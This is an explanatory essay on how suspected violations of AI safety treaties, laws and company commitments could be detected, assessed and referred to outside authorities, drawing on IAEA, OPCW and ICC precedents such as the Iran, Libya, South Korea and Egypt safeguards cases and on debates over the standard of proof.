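# Referring suspected violations of AI safety commitments to outside authorities: who detects, who decides, and by what vote

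## The path from suspicion to an outside authority

An AI safety commitment is a promise to limit or safeguard the development or use of artificial intelligence. Such promises appear in treaties, laws and the policies that AI companies publish for themselves. The inspectors or auditors who check that the parties keep these promises can seldom punish anyone. That power lies with an external authority, a body outside the verification system such as the United Nations Security Council, a regulator or a court. Referral is the formal act of sending a case to such an authority, and escalation is the whole path from the first suspicion to the referral.

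Most of what is known about escalating suspected violations comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for banned chemicals. Each employs inspectors, but a council of member states decides what to do about their reports. No such international organisation exists for AI, although several draft treaties would create one.

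The rules for escalating a case need to guard against both false accusations and delay. If a single official can refer a case, a false alarm or a planted tip may bring an innocent state or company before an authority with power to sanction it. If many parties have to agree first, a real violation may be over before they do. Delay is a greater danger for AI than for most weapons programmes, because a dangerous model can be trained in weeks or months, and its owner can then copy the resulting file.

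### Five steps

The path from a suspected violation to action by an outside authority has five steps. Someone detects a sign of a violation, someone assesses it, a body finds that a violation took place, a body refers the case to an outside authority, and that authority acts.

Almost anyone can detect a suspected violation. A technical body, the permanent expert staff that collects declarations, monitors, inspects and reports, does much of this work, but outsiders have made some of the most important discoveries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and recounts how each dealt with suspected cheating. An Iranian opposition group that wanted to bring down the government exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Such informants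 may be right and still have motives of their own, which is one reason to keep detection separate from the later steps.

Assessing a sign means working out what explains it. The technical body compares the sign with what the party declared, asks for an explanation and, if it has the right, visits. This step includes challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site, usually at another party's request. The technical body then produces a report, which has no legal effect of its own, even if it is damning.

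A finding is a formal decision that a party broke its commitment, and it has legal effect. Under a treaty, this decision is normally made by a governing council, a smaller body of member states that decides what to do with the technical body's reports. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41. The members are governments with allies and trade to protect, so a finding is partly a political act even when the evidence is a set of measurements.

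The council may refer the case at the same meeting, months later, or never. If it does, the outside authority decides whether to act. The IAEA's board, for instance, can take a case to the Security Council, but the agency cannot impose a penalty itself. Wasil and colleagues list trade restrictions, travel bans and frozen assets among the sanctions open to the Security Council, and each member state has to carry these out at home.

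Some agreements lack some of these steps. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no formal verification procedure, so states are left to consult each other about their suspicions. New START, the 2011 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had inspections but no outside authority to which either side could take a dispute. A joint commission handled disputes by consensus, so a finding against either side needed that side's consent. When the US State Department reported to Congress in January 2023 that Russia was not complying, Russia answered a month later by suspending its participation, and the United States later revoked the Russian inspectors' visas.

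One authority can instead hold nearly every step. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The White House decided on both the suspension and the later selective release. This process was fast, but it left outsiders asking what the evidence had been and who could have reviewed it, which are questions a separate finding is meant to answer.

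### Training runs and why their size matters

Most treaty proposals focus on one violation, an unauthorised training run. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer's software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

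Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows neither number can estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the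 capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second at peak.

Regulators worry about AI models' capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, but they cannot measure these before a model exists. They can estimate in advance how much computation its training will use. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, in a fairly regular way, and very large runs need thousands of chips and many megawatts of electricity, which are hard to hide. For these reasons, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's law on frontier models sets one at 10²⁶.

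Training computation is a rough proxy for danger, and it gets rougher with time. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, and developers now also improve performance by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A short additional run on a finished model can remove its safeguards using a tiny fraction of the original computation. Conversely, a huge run might produce a harmless model, such as a weather forecaster. A FLOP limit is therefore a good tripwire, but crossing it shows only that a developer has broken a rule, not that they have built something dangerous.

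### A data centre that draws too much power

In an invented example, a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the technical body has approved the safeguards. An operator in one member state has declared that its data centre trains nothing and only uses finished models to answer customers' queries. That work should draw about 20 megawatts, but the treaty's sealed meter has shown 30 for three weeks.

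The meter reading is the detection. To assess it, the technical staff begin with arithmetic. One H100, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws something like 1.4 kilowatts, so 10 unexplained megawatts could feed about 7,000 of them. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed for six weeks, or 3.63 million seconds, the total comes to

$$7{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.63 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

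which is the treaty's limit. A secret run that began when the surplus appeared would be half done.

An electricity meter can't be used to identify what is being computed. High power use may mean that customers sent more queries than the operator forecast, or that the cooling plant is failing. Customer demand usually falls at night, while a training run draws power steadily around the clock, so steady use overnight is some evidence of training. The evidence is weak because an operator can save other work for the night. The staff ask the operator for an explanation. It blames the cooling, then refuses a visit, saying that its server halls hold trade secrets.

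The staff report to the governing council that the power records do not match the declaration and that they cannot rule out a run above the limit. The council could find that the state allowed a forbidden run, which the evidence hardly proves, or that the state broke its duty to declare accurately and admit inspectors, which is easier to show. It could also ask the staff to gather more evidence. If it finds a violation, it may vote to refer the case to the Security Council, which could demand that the state halt the run. All this has to happen within three weeks, before the run finishes.

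### Treaties, laws and company promises

The same surplus of power would travel a different route if the broken promise stood in a law or in a company's policy.

Treaties bind states, and a state that joins one agrees to control the companies on its territory. The final outside authority for a suspected treaty violation is generally the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country or authorise force against it. The Council has ten members that serve two-year terms and five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. Most developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, are in the United States and China, so the two states most likely to host a forbidden training run could each block Council action against themselves.

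A law binds companies directly, and its external authority already exists. For the EU's AI Act, that authority is the European Commission; in California, it is the attorney general and the courts. The regulator often investigates, decides and imposes the fine itself, so referral is either just a handover between offices or unnecessary. The weakness of this route is its limited geographic reach. A regulator in Brussels, for example, cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

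Company promises have the weakest backing. The newest large example is the voluntary accord on AI controls that six firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reached with the Trump administration in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House set out a timetable on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor who detects and assesses violations, and a committee that comes close to making a finding, would be a real improvement on a company assessing itself. But none of the milestones requires the auditor or the committee to tell anyone outside the company. A broken promise reaches an outside authority only by another route,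 for instance if a statute makes the company's published policy binding, or if a consumer-protection agency treats the promise as a deception of customers.

| Step | Treaty | Law | Company promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Technical body, another state, an informant | Regulator, a whistleblower, the company's own report | Internal team, auditor, an employee |
| Assess | Technical body | Regulator's investigators | Auditor |
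| Find | Governing council | Regulator or court | Committee of the board |
| Refer | Governing council | Regulator, where only a court can punish | Nobody has a duty to |
| Act | Security Council | Regulator or court | The company, unless a law also applies |

### No international inspectorate in late 2026

For AI, the treaty column of that table is still hypothetical. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in July 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do test frontier models before release, but they are national bodies and test by voluntary agreement with the developers. Accascina was arguing for a UN evaluation unit, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but nothing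 governments did in the autumn has made his description outdated.

Neither of the UN's two new AI bodies inspects anything. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the state of the science, and according to a United Nations transcript, the panel is to update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is tasked with facilitating discussion, as described in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His government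 holds a veto, so his warning strongly suggests how the Council would receive a referral today.

Governments are divided even over supporting the two discussion bodies, the panel and the Dialogue. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution backing both by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reported 42 abstentions and noted that the text leaves out military AI. Neither the draft, which the full Assembly is due to take up in December, nor the informal plenary meeting on responsible AI planned for 15 December would create an inspectorate. The meeting is meant to build support for the Dialogue's session in May 2027.

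The United States and China have gone further than that, but only with each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held talks on AI in September. They then agreed to hold the talks regularly and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what they would contain or when the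 two countries would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding that a human must take part in any major military decision involving AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

An incident channel helps somewhat with detection, because a state can use it to report its own accidents or ask about another state's. But nobody is responsible for assessing the answer, and a dissatisfied state has no third party to take the case to. The arrangement is similar to New START in that respect, but it has no inspectors.

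Other governments want more. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed a call on 21 September for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and cited the IAEA as the precedent for verification. As Biometric Update noted, his proposal leaves open whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or rely on national governments for enforcement.

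## Why detection and referral are given to different bodies

The IAEA, which Singapore's foreign minister cited as his precedent, separates the people who look for violations from those who decide what to do about them. Its inspectors are international civil servants who may not take instructions from any government. They cannot refer a case to the Security Council. The Board of Governors can, but it has no inspectors other than the agency's.

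### The five steps of Article XII.C

The procedure is in Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the founding treaty that governments agreed in 1956. The drafters meant it for states that received nuclear assistance from the agency, but the agency now also applies it to safeguards agreements, in which a state promises to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. Pierre Goldschmidt's *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) divides the procedure into five steps. Goldschmidt ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, so he knows the procedure firsthand, but he also oversaw many of the reports he discusses.

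| Step | What Article XII.C requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspectors report to the Director General | They must report any non-compliance | What counts as non-compliance and what is a bookkeeping error |
| 2. The Director General sends the report to the Board | He must do so at once | How he words it |
| 3. The Board finds non-compliance | Nothing | The whole decision |
| 4. The Board calls on the state to put things right | It must, once it has made a finding | Which measures it asks for |
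| 5. The Board reports to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | It must, once it has made a finding | When, and in what terms |

The Board does not have to find non-compliance, even when the Director General has sent it a damning report. If it does make that finding, it must demand a remedy and tell the Security Council, though the Statute sets no deadline. The Board can do all this in one resolution or over several months. A Board that wants to keep a case away from the Security Council therefore has to avoid the finding, so it may decline to confirm what its own staff have established.

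The staff have some discretion because the Statute does not define non-compliance. For Goldschmidt, clear cases include diverting nuclear material from declared activities, failing to declare it, producing it in secret and obstructing inspectors. Smaller problems are harder to classify, such as admitting inspectors late, failing to account for some material or leaving an inconsistency unexplained. If such problems accumulate, the safeguards department and the Director General judge whether they warrant a separate report on that state. Otherwise the staff mention them in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers all the states under safeguards and which only member governments receive in full.

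Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides a second route to the Security Council. It requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, and it does not mention a finding. But the duty falls on "the Agency", and in practice the Board decides when to notify the Council, not the Director General. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, wrote to the UN about Libya in 2004 and Iran in 2006 because the Board had asked him to.

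The staff's independence is also limited. Each member state promises not to influence them, but the Board's governments decide on the cases that the Director General reports, and they also appoint him. He is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board.

### The argument for separation

A defender of this division would argue from four premises:

1. Technical experts can judge the facts better than governments can.
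2. Referring a state to the Security Council has political consequences, which no measurement can weigh.
3. Those who will bear the consequences should make the decision.
4. Inspectors keep their access only while states regard them as neutral.

If all of these claims are true, experts should detect and report suspected violations, and governments should decide whether to refer them. But there are objections to each claim, some of them serious.

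Experts judge the facts better. In November 1997 IAEA staff found two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. They later worked out from the samples that the plutonium had been separated no later than 1982. A committee of diplomats could not have done this. But if expertise is the reason for dividing the work, the staff should also make the finding of non-compliance, leaving the Board only the referral. Whether South Korea left the experiment out of its nuclear accounts is a factual question, and whether its safeguards agreement required it to report the experiment is a question of legal interpretation. The Statute gives both the finding and the referral to the Board. A defender could answer that "non-compliance" also implies a judgement of gravity, which sovereign states would accept from their peers but not from officials. That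 fairly describes what states will sign, but it has little to do with expertise.

Referral can lead to sanctions or worse, and it can wreck a negotiation that was about to end the violation. But the Security Council decides on sanctions, and the body that refers a case can do so gently. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and asked ElBaradei to report the matter to the Council "for information purposes only". Kofi Annan (2004), in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*, passed on the resolution, which also commended Libya for its cooperation. The United States stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya the following month, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. However, Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme, so the referral wasn't needed to put pressure on it. Governments with more to lose regard referral as a threat.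 South Korea, an American ally, [urged the agency not to report it], according to Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council* (2004).

It also seems fair that those who bear the consequences should decide. If the Security Council imposes sanctions, governments have to enforce them and their companies lose trade, while an inspector in Vienna loses nothing. But the governments on the Board are not necessarily the most exposed. A neighbour within range of a secret bomb may have no seat, while a country that hopes to sell reactors to the suspect may well have one, since the Statute reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute also does not require a governor to stand aside when the Board discusses that governor's own country. Bearing the consequences can distort a government's judgement as well as inform it, because a government that offends an ally suffers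 immediately, whereas the harm from ignoring a violation comes later and falls on everybody.

Keeping referral out of inspectors' hands may help them appear neutral, though there is only modest evidence for this. Inspectors need visas, escorts and honest answers, and officials might see an inspector who could personally send their state to the Security Council as a prosecutor and answer less openly. But states have also refused access to inspectors who could only report. South Korea turned down the agency's requests to visit a laser research centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in during March 2004, a month after its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access, came into force. Syria refused access to several suspected locations in 2008. Inspectors' reputation may matter slightly, but in South Korea the new legal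 right seems to have mattered more.

### Libya, Iran, South Korea and Egypt

Between 2003 and 2006 the Board dealt with four states that had kept nuclear material or experiments from the agency. These cases are a good test of the division of labour between the staff and the Board, because the staff reported all four within about fifteen months and the Board treated them very differently from one another.

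| State | Main staff report | The staff's words | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | November 2003 | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | Deplored the breaches in November 2003, found non-compliance in September 2005, reported it in February 2006 |
| Libya | February 2004 | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Found non-compliance and reported it in March 2004, for information only |
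| South Korea | November 2004 | Failed to report activities; "a matter of serious concern" | Chairman's conclusion, with no finding and no referral |
| Egypt | February 2005 | "repeated failures" to report; "a matter of concern" | Chairman's conclusion, with no finding and no referral |

Iran's case shows both the best use of the Board's discretion and its drawback. ElBaradei's first report, in June 2003, was fairly restrained. He wrote that Iran had failed to meet its obligations to report nuclear material and declare facilities (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*). His November report was harsher, describing a policy of concealment that had continued until the previous month (quoted in the Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*). Goldschmidt reads the November report as reporting non-compliance without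 using the term.

The Board did not refer Iran that month because three European governments had made a bargain. When the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom visited Iran on 21 October, Iran agreed to sign an Additional Protocol and to suspend uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 to make reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, material for a bomb. The ministers told Iran that if it kept these promises, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt reports that people took this to mean the three governments would not seek a referral in November. The IAEA (2003) resolution accordingly welcomes Iran's offer of cooperation and "strongly deplores" its past breaches, but it made no finding. Iran Watch's *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* preserves a draft that states the bargain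 more explicitly. Under the draft, the Board would deal with the past failures itself as long as Iran continued to cooperate actively.

By the summer of 2004 Iran had told the agency that it intended to resume enrichment-related work. The Board made its finding on 24 September 2005 but put off deciding when to report it. On 4 February 2006, almost 27 months after the damning report, it asked ElBaradei to send the Security Council the whole file, as his letter in Annan (2006) records. In return for waiting, the Board got a temporary suspension, which it could hardly have obtained if the report had gone to the Security Council automatically. Whether waiting was the better choice depends on how much enrichment Iran would otherwise have done, which nobody can know. In a dispute over a six-week training run, though, a governing council would have far less to gain from waiting, unless the operator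 stopped the run first.

South Korea's violations were smaller but not trivial. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) lists undeclared work between 1982 and 2000. In the 1980s South Korean scientists produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal. In 1982 they ran an experiment to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. In 2000 they used lasers to enrich uranium to an average of 10.2 per cent uranium-235. The highest level they reached was 77 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. They made only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, and a bomb needs many kilograms.

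Seven years passed between the first sign and the report. The agency had its two particles in 1997, but taking such samples from reactor laboratories was then a new technique, and the staff treated the result with caution. When they asked South Korea about it in December 1999, the government did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004. That August it disclosed the laser enrichment, having previously maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The government said scientists had acted without its knowledge. Some of the delay therefore came from technical caution and a state's denials, which can stall a case well before any government on the Board has to vote.

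The Board took fifteen days and adopted no resolution. Instead, its chair issued a conclusion (IAEA 2004) in which the Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant, that the experiments did not seem to have continued and that South Korea was cooperating. Goldschmidt believes that politics played a dominant part. South Korea was taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and condemning it would have been embarrassing when the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance.

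Egypt's case came three months later. Egypt had not declared 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making uranium metal and enrichment feedstock. It had also not declared 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Its scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in three undeclared laboratories. The Arms Control Association reported that there was no sign of a weapons programme and that the evidence so far matched Egypt's account. Again the Board made no finding, and this time it did not ask for the staff report to be made public. Goldschmidt rejects two excuses that Egypt's defenders could offer, that its scientists had published some of the work and that some of it was decades old. He argues that a state with a secret programme could publish a paper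 somewhere and later plead a minor oversight, and that Egypt's irradiation experiments had gone on between 1990 and 2003.

It was reasonable to treat Iran more severely than South Korea. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea admitted to everything Iran had done up to 2003, and compares the 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in South Korea's enrichment experiments with 8 kilograms in Iran's. But that comparison leaves out the about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide and 30 kilograms of uranium metal that, by Goldschmidt's figures, Iran also used in undeclared experiments. Goldschmidt also sees no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt, though he thinks some of South Korea's early behaviour could be read as an attempt to hide its failures.

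But severity should affect how the Board responds to a violation, and in these cases it affected whether the Board acknowledged one at all. Libya had worked on nuclear weapons for years and had obtained weapon designs, which is far worse than anything in South Korea or Egypt, but it also cooperated fully. The Board found Libya non-compliant and referred the case with a commendation for its cooperation. It could have done the same for South Korea eight months later, and I see no technical reason in the reports why it did not.

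The staff's wording divided the cases the same way the Board's decisions did. ElBaradei wrote of a "breach" of the obligation to comply for Iran and Libya, and of failures to report for South Korea and Egypt. The staff may have chosen milder words for milder cases, an explanation supported by the stronger wording they used on Iran in November 2003 than in June. Or they may have chosen words they expected the Board to accept. It is unclear from the reports alone which explanation is right, but either way, technical fact and political judgement were less clearly separated than the Statute suggests.

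Iran later used this confusion to claim that its referral had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt calls this wrong, since the report on Libya did not use the word either and nobody disputed Libya's referral. Still, the two cases that the Board had let pass made Iran's complaint of selective treatment easier to believe.

### Goldschmidt's remedy

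Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a report on a single state, outside the annual report, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance, or of progress on an earlier case, unless the Director General has expressly written otherwise. This would reverse the default, so the report's exact wording would no longer matter. The Board could still decide whether to make a finding, but it could not pretend that the staff had reported something less than a violation.

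He applies the rule to Syria, which in 2008 refused inspectors access to suspected locations and cleared and levelled ground soon after they asked to visit. Under the rule, that November's report would count as a report of non-compliance. If the staff thought the evidence too thin, they would have to add a paragraph saying that non-compliance was only possible and that the agency needed to verify without delay whether it had occurred. He also wants the Board to revisit the cases of South Korea and Egypt and find that both had been in non-compliance. The Board would commend their cooperation and report them to the Security Council for information only, as it did with Libya.

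If every report on a single state amounted to an accusation, staff might soften their reports, and a cautious Director General might put serious breaches in the annual report instead, with less detail. Goldschmidt considers this very unlikely. Staff could not risk playing down something that later proved to be part of a secret programme, because the agency's credibility would suffer. They would also have little reason to, because the Libyan precedent allows the Board to refer a case without harming the state.

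Goldschmidt's own work from a few months later weakens this reply. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), he examined the annual report for 2008 and concluded that the staff seemed reluctant to report fully and promptly. After October 2006, Egypt searched its nuclear holdings and found more undeclared material, which he thought the staff should have reported in May 2007. In 2007, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, an Egyptian nuclear site, but the annual report for that year did not mention them. The staff also wrote that they had found no diversion of declared material, which he called "correct but misleading" because the open questions concerned material that Egypt had not declared.

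He does not claim that Egypt was hiding a weapons programme, and he offers no evidence of why the staff held back. But they held back even under the existing rules, when a line in the annual report was not an accusation. They seem unlikely to become bolder once a separate report carries a formal charge. The remedy would probably work better alongside a fixed list of events that staff must always report, such as undeclared material, refused access and unexplained particles, because they would then have less room to hold back.

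Goldschmidt has some evidence for a milder measure, naming states in the annual report. The report for 2000 named five states that had not agreed to provide early design information on new nuclear facilities. A year later, all but Iran had agreed. The report for 2002 named four states that had signed an Additional Protocol more than five years earlier but not ratified it, and three ratified within a year of the Board's review. The numbers are small and some of the states may have been about to act anyway, but these cases suggest that a technical body can have some influence without any power to refer.

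### Two other ways to divide the work

The OPCW gave its staff a larger role in 2018. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could already establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint team with the United Nations had named culprits until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017. The following June, the OPCW's member states voted to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the organisation set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so. In its first report, in April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

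Naming a perpetrator is much closer to a finding than anything the IAEA's inspectors do, but governments still decided the consequences. The team reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the member states decided to suspend some of Syria's rights under the treaty, a penalty that Wasil and colleagues also record. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. Other governments had good reason to discount this objection, because Russia's veto had stopped the Council from doing so.

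Syria's government refused to deal with the team, as the argument from neutrality would predict. The investigators worked without its cooperation, using witnesses, samples, weapon fragments and satellite images. An AI inspectorate might find this harder, because most of the evidence of a training run sits on computers that the suspect controls, whereas people can carry victims and debris from a chemical attack across a border. If staff who name violators lose access as a result, the loss would therefore do more damage to an AI treaty than to a chemical weapons treaty.

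The International Criminal Court's prosecutor can open an investigation into war crimes and similar offences without a vote by governments, provided that a panel of judges authorises it, although the Security Council can suspend a case for a year at a time. The court therefore also separates the person who brings a case from the people who decide it, but both are independent officials. The principle that nobody should be both accuser and judge therefore doesn't require the IAEA's model, in which the judge is a committee of governments. An AI treaty could give the finding to a panel of judges or appointed experts and leave governments only the decision to refer.

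A prosecutor who can act without a vote still faces political pressure. In 2019 judges at the International Criminal Court refused to authorise an investigation in Afghanistan, partly because they expected too little cooperation for it to succeed. Appeal judges reversed the decision in March 2020, and that September the United States, whose personnel were among the possible suspects, imposed sanctions on the prosecutor. In Kenya, the prosecutor's office obtained authorisation to investigate in 2010 and later charged Uhuru Kenyatta, who became president while the case was under way. The office withdrew the charges in December 2014 for lack of evidence, and complained that his government had failed to hand over records it had requested.

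## How much proof a finding needs

The International Criminal Court has a written standard of proof for each stage of a case. Its prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation, "reasonable grounds" for an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. The IAEA's Board must act once it has found non-compliance, but the IAEA Statute sets no standard of proof for that finding.

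### From an anomaly to a finding

Nuclear inspectors often find irregularities, and most of them mean little. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) uses "discrepancy" for an inconsistency that the parties can readily resolve. An "anomaly" is more serious because it could indicate that a state has diverted nuclear material or misused a facility, or could stop the IAEA from reaching a conclusion. Carlson ran Australia's safeguards office for about two decades, so he has dealt with such questions on behalf of an inspected state.

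In the earlier example, a data centre declared 20 megawatts and draws 30. The surplus is an undisputed anomaly. It leads to a suspicion once the staff think a forbidden training run is a serious explanation, though two competent analysts may disagree about how serious. If the staff then try to rule out such a run and fail, they have an inability to verify. This describes the limits of what the inspectors know, and an innocent operator with a broken meter could be in the same position. None of these is a finding, which only the governing council can make.

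The technical work is designed to stop short of a finding. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) separate the purpose of a safeguards agreement from the technical objective of inspections, which is to detect an "indication" of non-compliance. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972 requires even less when staff account for nuclear material. They state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. They don't have to explain where the material went, so the Board has to make a yes-or-no decision based on a figure with a margin of error.

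### What the Board has to prove

By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance, beginning with Iraq in 1991, but it had no agreed definition of the term. Carlson sees why governments might like the flexibility, but he thinks the inconsistency could damage the system's credibility. He proposes defining non-compliance as a material breach, which in treaty law means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. He reasons that the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council, which should deal only with serious matters.

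Goldschmidt sets a lower bar. He treats a prolonged or deliberate failure to declare nuclear material as non-compliance, whatever the state wanted the material for. Carlson would presume that the failure may be part of a diversion and require the state to show otherwise. It might do so by showing that its officials were badly trained or its regulator was weak, problems he thinks were evident in South Korea and Egypt. They disagree more about whether purpose matters than about the facts of those cases. Goldschmidt's test is easier to apply, because inspectors can prove an omission more readily than a motive, but it would send more minor cases to the Security Council.

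If purpose does matter, it is hard to prove, because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb. The negotiators of the model agreement allowed for this by defining the aim of safeguards as detecting diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson considers this phrase essential because without it the agency would have to meet an impossible standard of proof.

The phrase lowers the burden of proof without removing it. According to Carlson, the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. The Board therefore needs enough evidence to make diversion the more likely explanation, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable alternative the state offers. It can't infer diversion just because it doesn't know what the material was for.

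The model agreement does not bind the Board to the balance of probabilities. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, and a state accused of building a secret bomb could reasonably ask for the same. Carlson's lower standard seems better suited to a body whose main power is to pass a case on. It would be harder to defend if a finding led automatically to punishment.

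### When inspectors cannot tell

Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. It can therefore report a state that fails to help resolve a well-founded doubt, even if the agency has not shown that the state diverted anything.

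Carlson draws on an American review of the negotiations, which says the paragraph lets the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". He argues that sufficient suspicion justifies a finding of non-compliance, which the Board must then report, even though the word "may" seems to let it do nothing. His reading is hard to reconcile with the review, which appears to describe a report made without any such finding.

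The IAEA's Board has treated non-compliance and the inability to rule out diversion as separate findings. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. In a separate paragraph, it found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The Board postponed reporting both findings to the Security Council.

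Iran's ambassador told the Board that day that the staff report contained no evidence of non-compliance or diversion, and that the resolution was therefore legally flawed (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, 2026). But neither finding depended on proof of diversion, and the claim about non-compliance is hard to accept because the Director General had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. Iran also could not have challenged the inability-to-verify finding in arbitration. The model agreement lets a state bring most disputes over the agreement's interpretation before three arbitrators, but it excludes findings under paragraph 19, so no independent tribunal reviews whether the Board had enough evidence.

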